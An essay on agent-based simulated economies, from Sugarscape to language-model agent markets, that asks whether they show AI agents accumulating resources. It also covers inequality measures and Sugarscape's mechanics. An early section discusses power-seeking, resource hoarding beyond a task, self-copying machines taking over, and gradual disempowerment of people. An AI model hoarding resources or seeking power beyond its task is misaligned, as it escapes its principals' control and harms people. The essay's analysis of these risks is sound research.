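# Simulated economies from Sugarscape to language-model agent markets as evidence about resource accumulation

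## What these simulations are and how concentration is measured

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow their own rules and their interactions produce the overall pattern. The modeller decides what each agent can see and do and what its surroundings contain, then runs the program in rounds. Social scientists have used the method to study epidemics, markets and segregated neighbourhoods, and since the 1990s they have built small artificial economies with it. In the best known, Sugarscape, agents collect sugar on a grid. Many of these economies end with a few agents holding most of the wealth. Since about 2023 researchers have also run economies whose agents are language models, and some more recent language-model agents trade real goods or money.

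### Agents and what they do

The program records each agent's cash, stock of goods and debts, and perhaps its place on a map. Each round, the agent observes part of the world and picks an action. The program checks that the action is possible, carries it out and updates the records. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found 737 papers that build economies of roughly this kind and graded them largely by how the agents make their choices.

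A rule-based agent follows a fixed rule that the modeller wrote, such as "move to the richest free square in sight". A learning agent revises its rule in response to results, either by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical score) or by evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the rules that did well. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads the state of its surroundings and chooses the next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, stores information between steps and calls outside tools.

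The source of a tendency to hoard depends on the type of agent. In a rule-based agent, the tendency is written in the code, where anyone can read it. In a learning agent, it comes from the reward and the agent's history. In a language-model agent, it might come from the text the model first learned from, later training, or the prompt. A model that accumulates wealth when instructed to maximise it is following its instruction, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do under a different one.

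An agent's wealth in these simulations changes when it gathers resources from the environment, trades goods or money with other agents, or reinvests. Reinvesting means spending part of its holdings on something that raises its later income, such as a tool, a field, a hired worker or a copy of itself. Most agents must also consume. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community of 25 language-model agents that start with between 7 and 9 units each and use up about one unit a day. They earn more by working at one of three factories, each of which splits its output equally among the workers present. An agent that cannot cover its daily consumption drops out of the population.

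### Why a slight tendency might matter

An acquisitive disposition is an agent's tendency to gather or keep more resources than its task requires. A slight tendency is a nuisance in a single agent, but companies may deploy the same few models in enormous numbers. The worry in AI safety is that these slight tendencies could then add up to concentrated control of resources, even if no single agent does anything dramatic.

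Resources help with almost any goal because most goals take money, materials, energy or computing power, and having more of these usually allows a better result. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that cares only about winning at chess. The robot could still use money for books and tutors, and computing power to run its algorithms.

Omohundro also concludes that the robot would break into computers and rob banks. Thorstad (2026) objects to this step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent may therefore not pursue a resource that would help it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker version of the original idea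 with a formal model of agents that maximise expected utility. In the model, power is useful for most goals, but it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals, so the result may predict little. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent is far more likely to have that chance in a simulated world of six agents than in a national economy.

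There is also some experimental evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a 2020 experiment in which learning agents played hide-and-seek. They scored points only for hiding or finding, yet the hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them into barricades. The hiders needed those blocks to hide, so the result doesn't show agents taking more than their task required.

Whether slight tendencies add up depends a good deal on whether they are independent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI agents that shop for people and sometimes choose wrongly. The mistakes don't distort market prices if every buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A bias that all the agents share does not average out, and language models do share biases. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), most pairs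 of models leaned the same way across a range of opinions, and agreement was closest within a model family. In the simulated financial market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable models behaved more alike, which improved prices when their shared reasoning was right and did damage when they had all taken in the same misinformation. These two studies support the worry that many agents would repeat the same tendency, but neither measured hoarding, so they leave open whether that tendency would be acquisitive.

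Hadfield and Koh also describe a theoretical model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which a small difference can lead to a complete takeover. Machines in the model make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than one for one, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from the sound ones. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. A type that multiplies 2 per cent faster than its rivals each round grows from one in a thousand to half the population in about 350 rounds. This result depends on copying, however, and an economy whose agents cannot copy themselves or otherwise reinvest lacks that mechanism.

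If every agent keeps 2 per cent more than it needs, inequality among the agents stays the same, but the share of resources they hold together grows compared with people's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which people keep significant wealth in absolute terms while AI systems command a growing share of economic resources and make a growing share of the decisions. Ownership complicates the matter, because an agent normally acts for a principal, the person or organisation that owns what it gains. *How to Count AIs* (2026), discussing corporations run by AI systems, notes that a human owner has little inclination to let the company's assets serve an AI's private goal. A simulation with no people and no owners can show only how wealth spreads among the agents.

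### The Lorenz curve, the Gini coefficient and the top share

The Lorenz curve plots the cumulative share of wealth against the cumulative share of the population, counted from poorest to richest. If four agents hold 1, 2, 3 and 14 units, for example, the poorest quarter holds 5 per cent of the 20 units, the poorest half holds 15 per cent, and the poorest three quarters hold 30 per cent. The curve is a straight diagonal when all agents hold the same amount, and it falls further below that diagonal as holdings become more unequal.

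The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It is 0 when all hold the same and approaches 1 when one agent holds everything. For n holdings sorted from smallest to largest, with xᵢ the holding in place i,

G = 2 × Σ(i × xᵢ) / (n × Σxᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

For the four agents, the sum of place times holding is 1 + 4 + 9 + 56 = 70, so G = 140/80 − 5/4 = 0.5. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) applies the same formula to the citations that websites receive from AI search engines, and gets 0.4 for citation counts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

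In a small group the Gini coefficient cannot get close to 1. If one agent holds everything, the first term of the formula equals 2 and G equals (n − 1)/n, so the maximum is 0.83 for six agents and 0.75 for four. *Headphones on the wire* (2017) corrects for this by dividing G by its maximum, which raises the coefficient for the four agents above from 0.5 to 0.67. Without a correction like this, Gini coefficients from a world of six agents and a world of a thousand are not on the same scale.

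Different distributions can also have the same Gini. Holdings of 0, 0, 10 and 10 also give 0.5. The top share is the fraction of all wealth that the richest agent or richest few hold. It distinguishes the two cases, because the richest agent has 70 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second. Official statistics often add the ratio of the richest fifth's income to the poorest fifth's, one of the measures that Chasiotis and Karlis (2024) treat in *On the estimation of complex statistics combining different surveys*. That ratio cannot be calculated when the poorest fifth have no income.

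Measured concentration depends heavily on what the researcher counts. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) examines a live economy of 22 agent seats, where the Gini was 0.58 on a measure that taxes and refunds had evened out and 0.745 on a raw count of nodes, which tracks the agents' activity more directly. Because there are so few seats, the 95 per cent interval around the lower figure is wide, running from 0.41 to 0.72. The choice of unit, whether agents or the principals they work for, matters as much. If ten agents hold equal amounts and six of them work for one company, the Gini among agents is 0 even though that company controls 60 per cent of the wealth.

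### Skew, persistence and compounding

A Gini coefficient or a top share measures skew at one moment, the extent to which a few agents hold much more than the typical agent. Skew, persistence (the rich stay rich) and compounding (having wealth helps an agent gain more) can each occur without the other two. Reports of simulated economies often infer persistence or compounding from skew alone.

Resources can be skewed on any given day without anyone accumulating them. Suppose four agents have food that spoils overnight, and a daily lottery gives one of them 17 units and the others 1 each. The Gini coefficient is 0.6 every evening, so a single snapshot would look like an oligarchy. But each agent is the rich one on a quarter of the days, on average, and winning one day doesn't improve an agent's chance of winning the next.

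Suppose the four agents instead start with 97, 99, 101 and 103 units, and each gathers and eats one unit a day. The Gini is about 0.01. Their ranking never changes, so persistence is complete, but there is very little inequality, and the richest agent gains no faster than the poorest.

Compounding can occur without inequality. If four agents each start with 10 units and earn 10 per cent a round on their holdings, each gains 1 unit in the first round, 1.1 in the second and 1.21 in the third. Their gains grow as their holdings grow, but all four remain equal, so there is no ranking among them that could persist.

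Measuring persistence requires records of the same agents at two or more times. The usual measure is the rank correlation between starting and final wealth, 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is each agent's change in rank. It is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With few agents, a high value can easily arise by chance. If two neighbours in a ranking of four agents swap places, the correlation is 0.8, but a random shuffle of four agents gives at least that value one time in six. When everyone starts with the same amount, there are no starting ranks, so the researcher has to measure from a later round.

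With a larger population, a researcher can make a more detailed check by tracking movement between wealth fifths. The researcher sorts the agents into five equal groups by wealth at an early date and again at a later one, then counts how many from each early group land in each late group. About 20 per cent of the poorest fifth would end up in the richest if early wealth made no difference, and none would if nobody changed groups.

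Compounding is the hardest of the three to establish, because rich agents may gain quickly for reasons unrelated to their wealth. Suppose one agent gathers 3 units a round and another gathers 1, purely because the first sees further. After ten rounds they hold 30 and 10. The gap has widened every round, but the richer agent's wealth contributed nothing to its gains. The Gini doesn't reveal compounding either, since it stays at 0.5 when holdings of 1, 2, 3 and 14 each compound by 10 per cent. Establishing compounding requires measuring the extra income that extra holdings cause, with ability and position held equal. Researchers can do this in a simulation by giving a randomly chosen agent a bonus at the start, rerunning the world, and checking whether the agent's later income rises.

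*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) makes a similar comparison, measuring how unequally listeners are distributed among 48 songs. When language-model agents chose without seeing one another's choices, the Gini of the songs' market shares averaged 0.446 across 13 models. It rose to 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. Popular songs becoming more popular because of their popularity accounts for the increase, but not for the inequality already present when agents chose independently.

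### When the agents' disposition is the cause

A simulated world could show skew, persistence and compounding even if none of its agents were greedy. Unequal endowments (the wealth, abilities and position that agents start with) can produce all three, and so can rules that pay interest on holdings. The claim that the agents' disposition caused the outcome is therefore a fourth claim, and no distribution, however unequal, can show whether it is true. Testing it requires changing the agents while keeping the rules and endowments fixed. One way is to run baseline agents, which have no strategy or only a trivial one, in the same environment and measure how much concentration its rules produce alone. Another is to keep the same model and strengthen or weaken a single tendency.

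The song experiment allows a rough comparison of different choosers. With no social influence, the Gini was 0.446 for the language models and 0.187 for people in the original human experiment. This suggests that the difference comes from the choosers, because copies of one model seem to have more similar tastes than people do, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled version of this test. They kept their factory community the same and used prompts to strengthen or remove one human value at a time, with an unsteered group for comparison. Emphasising power held the population down for the length of the run, and removing benevolence made it collapse. They also varied how many agents received the altered value, which bears on the worry about slight tendencies repeated many times. Survival shifted abruptly rather than gradually,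 once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence or about three quarters were prompted to emphasise power. Their main outcome was how many agents survived, and cash inequality was only a side indicator, so the experiment is a better model of how to test the fourth claim than evidence for it.

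## Sugarscape: skewed wealth from gathering alone

Joshua Epstein, a social scientist, and Robert Axtell, a computer modeller, built Sugarscape at the Brookings Institution and published it in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). They wanted to find out which familiar social patterns a few simple rules would produce, using the model as a kind of laboratory for social science.

Skewed wealth was one of the first patterns Epstein and Axtell looked for in Sugarscape. Vilfredo Pareto measured highly skewed distributions of income and wealth in the nineteenth century, and economists have since taken such skew as a given in human societies, as Tyson recounts in *Artificial Societies* (1997). In real economies, banks, heirs, employers or monopolies might be responsible. The basic version of Sugarscape has none of these (Epstein and Axtell add trade, credit and inheritance in later chapters of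 their book), so any skew has to come from gathering and eating.

### The rules

*Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) sets out the exact rules of the wealth experiment. The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges join, so an agent that walks off the right-hand side reappears on the left. Each cell has a fixed capacity of 0 to 4 units of sugar. The land has two peaks, where the capacity is 4, with a valley between them and a sugarless desert around the outside. All cells start full. After an agent empties a cell, the sugar grows back by one unit per step until the cell is full again.

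Each agent has a metabolism, which is the amount of sugar it must eat every step. It also has a vision, which is the number of cells it can see to the north, south, east and west, but not diagonally. The program randomly draws both traits for each agent, as well as a starting stock of sugar and a maximum age. For each draw, every whole number in its range is equally likely.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
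| Number of agents | 250 |
| Starting sugar | 5 to 25 units |
| Metabolism | 1 to 4 units per step |
| Vision | 1 to 6 cells |
| Maximum age | 60 to 100 steps |
| Regrowth | 1 unit per cell per step |

On its turn, an agent compares its own cell with the unoccupied cells it can see and picks the one with the most sugar. If several tie, it takes the nearest, choosing at random among those equally near. It moves there, adds all the sugar in the cell to its stock, and subtracts its metabolism. If the stock is then zero or less, the agent dies of hunger. It also dies when it passes its maximum age, however rich it is.

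Agents act one at a time, in random order, so an early mover may empty or occupy the best cell before a neighbour moves. Once all have moved, the program replaces each dead agent with a new one that has random traits and starts on a random free cell. The dead agent's sugar disappears. Agents can store unlimited sugar, and an agent that already holds hundreds of units still takes all the sugar from every cell it lands on.

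A hypothetical agent has a vision of 3, a metabolism of 2 and a stock of 10. In the first step, the two best free cells in sight hold 3 units each. The agent goes to the nearer one, two cells east rather than three cells north, gathers 3, eats 2 and has 11. In the second step, it moves to a full cell of 4 and ends with 13. In the third, its neighbours have already taken the rich cells and the best one left holds 2, so it gathers 2, eats 2 and stays at 13. In the fourth, no free cell in sight holds more than the 1 unit that has regrown on the agent's own cell, so it stays put, gathers 1, eats 2 and drops to 12.

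An agent with a metabolism of 1 that made the same moves would have 16 units by then, and one with a metabolism of 4 would have 4. All three gathered 10 units in four steps. The agent with a metabolism of 4 would soon starve unless it found ground with more sugar.

### How unequal the agents become

At the start, a histogram of the agents' wealth is roughly symmetrical around 15 units. By the end, most agents are bunched at the poor end, with a long, thin tail of rich ones. Epstein and Axtell found the same shape across a wide range of settings. *Sugarscape*, Quinqueton's (2004) course slides on their book, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.230 at the start and 0.503 at the end, with inequality growing as total wealth grows. The starting figure reflects only the random endowments, since stocks spread evenly over the whole numbers from 5 to 25 have a Gini of 0.233.

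Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a replication with 250 agents, the same lifespans and the same replacement of the dead. The wealth distribution hardly changed after about 200 steps, twice the longest possible life. By then, a quarter of the agents held less than about 10 units, half held less than about 20, and three quarters held less than about 40, while the richest had more than 150. The chapter gives no Gini, but reports that the distribution looks close to lognormal (the logarithms of wealth form a bell curve), except for a shortened right tail. A lognormal distribution with those quartiles has a Gini of about 0.53, and the shorter tail would lower that slightly, so the replication is consistent with 0.503.

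According to Epstein and Axtell, agents with above-average wealth often have both high vision and low metabolism, and the very wealthiest were also born high on a sugar peak and have lived a long time. *The Gods of Sugarscape* (Peterson, 1996) describes some poor agents with short sight and low metabolism, which gather just enough to live on in the badlands because the much richer land is a little beyond what they can see.

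Epstein and Axtell also measured income, which they define as the sugar an agent harvests in a period minus what it eats. Income was much less skewed than wealth, so the income gap between rich and poor agents in any one step is modest, and the large differences in wealth build up over time.

### Whether the tail is a power law

Pareto's name is also attached to the claim that the richest part of a distribution follows a power law, meaning that the fraction of people with more than x is proportional to x^(−α) for some constant α. If α is 1.5, doubling x always divides the number of people above it by about 2.8, whether x is a thousand or a billion. Such a tail has no fixed upper limit, and a tiny group can own a large share of the total wealth.

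Epstein told Tyson that the Pareto law held up in run after run, but Tyson describes only high skew, which is a weaker claim than the law's formula. Impullitti and Rebmann (2002), in *An Agent-Based Model of Wealth Distribution*, built a hunter-gatherer model of the same type and report that they failed to reproduce the law. In a review, *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics*, Quang, Jung and colleagues (2018) also conclude that wealth in Sugarscape does not follow it perfectly. The shortened tail in the textbook replication is further evidence against the formula.

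The rules make an unlimited power law impossible. An agent gathers at most 4 units per step and eats at least 1, so it gains at most 3. It starts with at most 25 units and lives for at most about 100 steps, so the largest possible fortune is about 325 units, roughly 16 times the median in the textbook run. A human economy has no comparable ceiling. Sugarscape reproduces the lopsided shape of real wealth distributions, but not the extreme fortunes at the top.

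### What happens when the settings change

Modellers have chosen agents' starting sugar in different ways with little effect on the outcome, according to Isaac (2024) in *Sugarscape*, a set of American University lecture notes that gives every agent 15 units. Izquierdo and colleagues treat the model as a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one, and prove that any state can eventually lead to any other. The long-run distribution of wealth is therefore the same whatever the first state was, which helps to explain why starting sugar matters so little. After about 100 steps, every original agent has died and been replaced by a random newcomer. The proof does not cover changes to the range from which all newcomers draw their sugar, because that range is part of the model's rules.

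Quang and colleagues report that inequality also survives changes to metabolism. However, Impullitti and Rebmann found that the Gini coefficient fell as the agents' average vision rose. One plausible reason is that short-sighted agents get stuck on poor land while better cells lie just out of view, so improving everyone's sight narrows the gap in what they can reach.

In *Simulation of Emergence in Artificial Societies*, Foguelman, Ferreyra and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller version with 50 agents on a 30 by 30 grid, lives of only 5 to 25 steps, and metabolisms of 1 or 2. The Gini rose from about 0.22 and settled at 0.42, and they note that the final value depended heavily on how the sugar was laid out. The book's results are therefore hard to match exactly, because Epstein and Axtell described their terrain only in words and a picture, and later modellers had to read the sugar capacities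 off the image. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), who rebuilt every feature in the book for *Replacing Sugarscape*, add that the book's documentation is too incomplete to recover the starting configuration of a particular run. The second decimal of 0.503 therefore deserves little weight. Replications agree that the Gini rises far above its starting value, and with settings like these one should expect it to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55.

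In the version of the model that Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape* describes, agents don't die of old age and nobody replaces the dead. The grid starts with 400 agents, and hunger cuts them to about 250. The survivors tend to have high vision or low metabolism, and most can live for ever, so their stockpiles grow without limit and the distribution of wealth never settles. Quinqueton's slides show the effect of this selection, with average vision rising from 3.5 to 4.1 cells and average metabolism falling from 2.5 to 1.8. Tesfatsion, in a review of *Growing Artificial Societies*, notes that Epstein and Axtell added limited lifespans and replacement for the experiments on wealth. These rules make the distribution stable enough to measure, but they also help determine its shape.

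### Skew without compounding

In *Sugarscape 3 Wealth Distribution*, a version that Li and Wilensky wrote in 2009 for the modelling language NetLogo, holding 200 units of sugar rather than 2 does not help an agent see further or gather faster. The agent chooses a cell based on where it stands, how far it can see, which cells are free and how much sugar they hold. It then harvests whatever is in that cell. Neither step depends on how much sugar the agent already has.

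A small example shows how much skew can arise anyway. Suppose 16 agents all start with nothing. Each gathers 0, 1, 2 or 3 more units of sugar per step than it eats, and each is 10, 30, 50 or 70 steps old, with one agent for every combination of net gain and age. An agent's wealth is then its net gain multiplied by its age.

| Net gain per step | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
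| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 150 | 210 |

The agents hold 960 units in total, so the mean is 60, but the median is 40. The richest four have 100, 140, 150 and 210 units, which is 62.5 per cent of the total. The poorest eight together hold 9 per cent. The Gini coefficient is 0.55, a little above the figure for Sugarscape.

In the table, gains are spread evenly from 0 to 3 and ages evenly from 10 to 70. Wealth is skewed because it is the product of the two, so the few agents that are both productive and old end up far ahead. If all 16 agents were the same age, the Gini of their wealth would be 0.42, the same as the Gini of their incomes. If they all had the same positive gain and differed only in age, the wealth Gini would be 0.31. This fits the finding that income in Sugarscape is less skewed than wealth. The effect of age also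 means that limited lifespans can raise inequality. Death caps the largest fortunes, but it also creates a population of mixed ages, in which newcomers with almost nothing live alongside agents that have been saving for 70 steps.

One test for compounding is to give one of these agents an extra 100 units and change nothing else. Twenty steps later, the agent is exactly 100 units ahead of where it would have been, whereas it would be about 149 units ahead if holdings grew by 2 per cent a step.

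Stored sugar does help in one way in the full model, by keeping an agent alive. An agent that eats one unit more than it finds in each step will last 25 steps with a stock of 25 but only 5 steps with a stock of 5. In the extra time it may reach better land. A larger stock can therefore raise an agent's lifetime harvest, though it never raises the harvest in any given step. This matters most to poor agents, because another hundred units do nothing for an agent that already covers its needs.

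An agent with good eyesight and a small appetite will usually stay richer than neighbours with worse traits for as long as it lives. But it lives for at most 100 steps, and then its wealth disappears and a new agent with random traits replaces it. The distribution stays skewed for thousands of steps, while the richest agents keep changing.

In *Case study*, Kearney, Mattison and Thompson wanted to test the argument that taxing the rich makes a society less productive. Wealth in Sugarscape produces nothing, so they had to add a rule to make this effect possible. Under their rule, agents leave some sugar behind whenever they move off a cell, and richer agents leave more. A 20 per cent tax on holdings, collected every ten steps and shared out equally, then cut average wealth from 358 to 157. A relatively high tax brought the Gini down to 0.02. Even with this rule, wealth does not compound privately,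 because whichever agent reaches the cell next collects the sugar.

### Do fair rules lead to inequality?

Every agent in Sugarscape follows the same rule, and none can cheat, steal or exploit another, yet a few end up with most of the sugar. Many people go beyond the model and conclude that inequality is simply what happens when individuals pursue their own needs in a world of limited resources. Quang and colleagues come close to this view when they call the inequality a characteristic of the model itself and the result of interaction among agents. The Runestone textbook more cautiously suggests that inequality is characteristic of many economies, even very simple ones, without claiming that Sugarscape explains why real wealth distributions have heavy tails.

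The problem with this reading is that the agents follow the same rule but are otherwise unequal. The designers gave some of them six times the vision of others and a quarter of the appetite. They placed some on a sugar peak and others in a desert, and had them enter at different times and die at different ages. The 16 agents in the table above never meet, compete or affect one another, yet their Gini is 0.55. Interaction therefore isn't necessary for this much inequality, although competition for the best cells may well add to it in the full model. Epstein and Axtell's conclusion was narrower than the popular one. They wrote that skewed wealth seems characteristic of "heterogeneous agents extracting resources from a landscape of fixed capacity", and they had built both the heterogeneity and the fixed capacity into the model.

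An experiment without those ingredients gives the fair-rules reading some support. In *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, Stevenson (2021) gave every agent a vision of 6 and a metabolism of 3, and every cell a capacity of 4 units. Agents did not die of old age. Inequality still appeared, with Gini coefficients of about 0.69 and 0.73 in two of the scenarios, each averaged over 100 runs. Inequality therefore does not require differences in ability or land either.

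Those two high Gini figures are less dramatic than they look, because the Gini measures how wealth is shared and not how much there is. In both scenarios, roughly 900 agents together held only about 500 units of surplus sugar, or little more than half a unit each, when an agent needs 3 units to get through a single step. Nearly every agent lived from hand to mouth, and a few had a small reserve.

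Stevenson also replaced one source of inequality with another, the advantage of arriving early. His population starts from a single agent and grows by reproduction, and newborns begin with no sugar. The first few agents have a rich and almost empty world to themselves and build up large stocks before it fills. Their descendants are just as capable but arrive when the land is already crowded. In the low-fertility scenario, the founders' advantage lasted so long that the distribution of wealth had still not settled after 35,000 steps, long after the population had stopped growing. The founders' stocks shrank throughout that period, but so slowly that the founders stayed rich, again without any compounding.

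Every Sugarscape agent has an acquisitive disposition by the definition used here, because the movement rule makes it take all the sugar in a cell even if it needs only one unit. Foguelman and colleagues tested a variant in which agents harvest no more than they need to eat that step whenever the Gini is above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, which is below the starting Gini, the final Gini was 0.27 instead of 0.42.

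Part of that result is true by construction. An agent that gathers only what it eats cannot add to its stock, so inequality stays close to what the endowments created. The comparison still separates the cause of stockpiles from the cause of their unequal sizes. Agents build stockpiles because they take everything, but they all do this, so the difference between an agent with 150 units and one with 10 must depend on eyesight, appetite, birthplace and age.

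## Trade, lending, inheritance and learning in artificial societies

In basic Sugarscape, stored sugar can keep an agent alive but cannot earn more sugar. Epstein and Axtell later let agents trade, leave sugar to their children and lend it at interest, and other modellers have since added investment, taxes and agents that learn. Some of these rules let rich agents gain faster because they are rich, while others only preserve or rearrange existing differences.

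### How agents trade

Trade needs a second good, which Epstein and Axtell called spice. Spice has two peaks of its own, in the corners of the map with little sugar, and every agent has a separate metabolism for it. An agent dies when it runs out of either good, so one that lives on a sugar peak can starve for lack of spice.

With two needs, an agent must be able to compare a stock of 8 sugar and 2 spice with a stock of 5 and 5. Epstein and Axtell gave it a welfare function of the type that economists call Cobb-Douglas. For an agent that holds x units of sugar and y of spice, and eats m units of sugar and n of spice per step,

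W = x^(m/(m + n)) × y^(n/(m + n))

If both metabolisms are 1, W is the square root of x times y, which is 4 for the lopsided stock and 5 for the balanced one. The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of spice the agent would give up for one more unit of sugar, when the amounts are small:

MRS = (y/n) / (x/m)

The terms y/n and x/m are the number of steps the agent's spice and sugar would last, respectively. If the rate is above 1, the agent would run out of sugar first, so it values sugar more highly than spice.

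The documentation of Mesa, a software library for agent-based models, describes the trading rule. Two neighbours compare their marginal rates of substitution (MRS) and do not trade if these are equal. Otherwise, the agent with the higher MRS gives spice in exchange for sugar. The price p, in units of spice per unit of sugar, is the geometric mean of the two rates, √(MRS of A × MRS of B). They exchange one unit of sugar for p units of spice if p is 1 or more, and one unit of spice for 1/p units of sugar if p is below 1. They trade only if the exchange raises both agents' welfare and does not reverse which of them has the higher MRS. They repeat this until no exchange meets both conditions.

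Suppose A holds 8 sugar and 2 spice, B holds 2 sugar and 8 spice, and all metabolisms are 1.

| Exchanges so far | A's sugar and spice | B's sugar and spice | A's MRS | B's MRS | Price | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 7 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 0.43 | 2.33 | 1 | 4.58 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 | none | 5.00 |

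If neither agent finds more food, the trade lets each survive five steps instead of two. Both hold 10 units before and after it, so the trade makes both better off and leaves the inequality between them at zero.

A rich agent gets no better price under this rule, because the rate depends on the ratio of the two goods, not on how much the agent owns. If A held 80 sugar and 20 spice, its rate would still be 0.25 and its first exchange with B would still be at a price of 1. After that, A's rate hardly moves, because one unit is a small part of its stock, and each unit of B's spice buys more sugar than the last. When they stop after four exchanges, B has 7.8 sugar and 4 spice, or 11.8 units in all, while A has gone from 100 units to 98.2. B's welfare rises by 40 per cent and A's by 5 per cent. Being rich does not help an agent get richer through this kind of trade, which in this case slightly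 favours the poorer agent.

### What trade did to Sugarscape

When Epstein and Axtell let agents trade, the land supported more of them, but wealth became more unequally distributed. *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, a guide from the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science, reports that in a later re-implementation by Iain Weaver, the same terrain supported about 115 agents without trade and about 130 with it. The difference was larger when agents also had to reproduce to sustain the population. Without trade, about four in five populations crashed after one generation and usually died out soon afterwards. With trade, about four in five came close to extinction but recovered and grew far beyond the original 500 agents.

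The price rule does not favour the rich, so the extra skew most likely arises because trade changes who survives. Trade saves poor agents that would otherwise have starved, which adds to the bottom of the distribution. It also adds to the top by saving agents that have accumulated a large stock of one good on a peak but would have died for lack of the other.

Epstein and Axtell found that trade also left agents with identical endowments and preferences at different levels of welfare, because each agent bargains only with its neighbours and prices differ from place to place. When agents were long-lived and their preferences never changed, prices settled close to the level at which supply would equal demand, but the agents still traded less than economic theory predicts and missed some of the possible gains. When agents had finite lives and changing preferences, prices varied more widely and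 the average price moved like a random walk.

### Inheritance and credit

In Sugarscape without inheritance, an agent's sugar vanishes when it dies, which limits how large a fortune can grow. The inheritance rule instead divides the sugar among the agent's children. In Weaver's version, this rule noticeably increased the number of rich agents. It also slowed natural selection, because agents born with short sight or large appetites could live on what their parents left and pass on their traits. Epstein and Axtell had made the same point against Social Darwinists, who object that aid to the poor weakens selection but overlook that inheritance from rich parents does too.

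Inheritance lets wealth persist from one generation to the next, so a line of single heirs can keep building on the same fortune long after an agent's maximum lifespan of 100 steps. It does not add compounding, because an inherited unit of sugar earns no more than a gathered one. How much inheritance raises concentration depends on family size, since an only child would inherit all of a 200-unit fortune, while four children would get 50 units each.

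Lending lets agents use wealth to gain more wealth. An agent of childbearing age that has too little sugar to reproduce may borrow from a neighbour. A fertile lender can lend whatever it holds beyond its own needs for reproduction, and an infertile agent can lend up to half its wealth. In the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's version, the borrower repays the loan with interest after ten steps. At 10 per cent interest, an old agent with 100 units can lend 50 and get back 55, while one with 20 units can lend 10 and get back 11. Their interest income is proportional to their wealth and adds to the sugar they gather.

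The same arithmetic works against a borrower that cannot pay in full. It pays half its wealth, and the rest of the debt becomes a new loan with further interest. For example, a borrower that owes 44 units and has 20 pays 10, then owes interest on the remaining 34.

The lending rule limits this compounding because agents can lend only to neighbours, a loan cannot exceed what the borrower lacks, and the debt lapses if either agent dies. A very rich agent may therefore be unable to lend out most of its wealth. *The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015), a formal restatement of the model, lists the interest rate and the length of a loan among the constants the modeller chooses.

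Epstein and Axtell found that chains of credit formed, with some agents borrowing from one neighbour while lending to another. The population divided into pure lenders at the top, agents that both lent and borrowed in the middle, and pure borrowers at the bottom. In Weaver's version, the proportions of these groups stayed steady even when food grew more slowly.

Much of this apparent class system may reflect the agents' life cycle. Only fertile agents can borrow, and any infertile agent with sugar can lend, so an agent that borrows when young can easily become a lender when old. Stable proportions would look the same whether the lenders were a permanent elite or the current generation of the elderly, so one would have to follow individual agents or families to tell which they were.

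Adding inheritance to the model with credit shrank the top two groups and left most agents neither lending nor borrowing, because sugar stayed in families and fewer agents needed loans. Children inherited the loans their parents had made but not their parents' debts. Inheritance may therefore make family fortunes last longer while reducing the lending through which wealth compounds.

Investment can compound even when no agent borrows. In a model in the CoMSES library of simulation code, agents harvest and trade food and non-renewable goods. The non-renewable "technology" an agent owns adds to the labour it can perform, so, unlike in Sugarscape, an agent with more property can produce more in the next round. Agents with more technology than others gain relatively more power, wealth concentrates, and the Gini coefficient rises.

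### Sharing with starving neighbours

Stevenson (2023), in *Local Sharing and Sociality Effects on Wealth Inequality*, tested whether gifts from rich to poor have the opposite effect, using the identical agents and uniform land of his earlier model. An agent about to starve asks its neighbours in the four adjacent cells for help. The willing neighbour with the largest surplus gives it just enough to survive the step.

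Sharing halved the population's total wealth and average age. There were more poor agents and fewer rich ones, and Stevenson found that no agents were better off. One probable reason is that sharing adds no food. The land regrows at most 2,500 units of sugar a step, enough to feed about 833 agents that eat 3 units each. Each gift comes out of the giver's reserve and the recipient eats it immediately, so the population has less stored for the next shortage.

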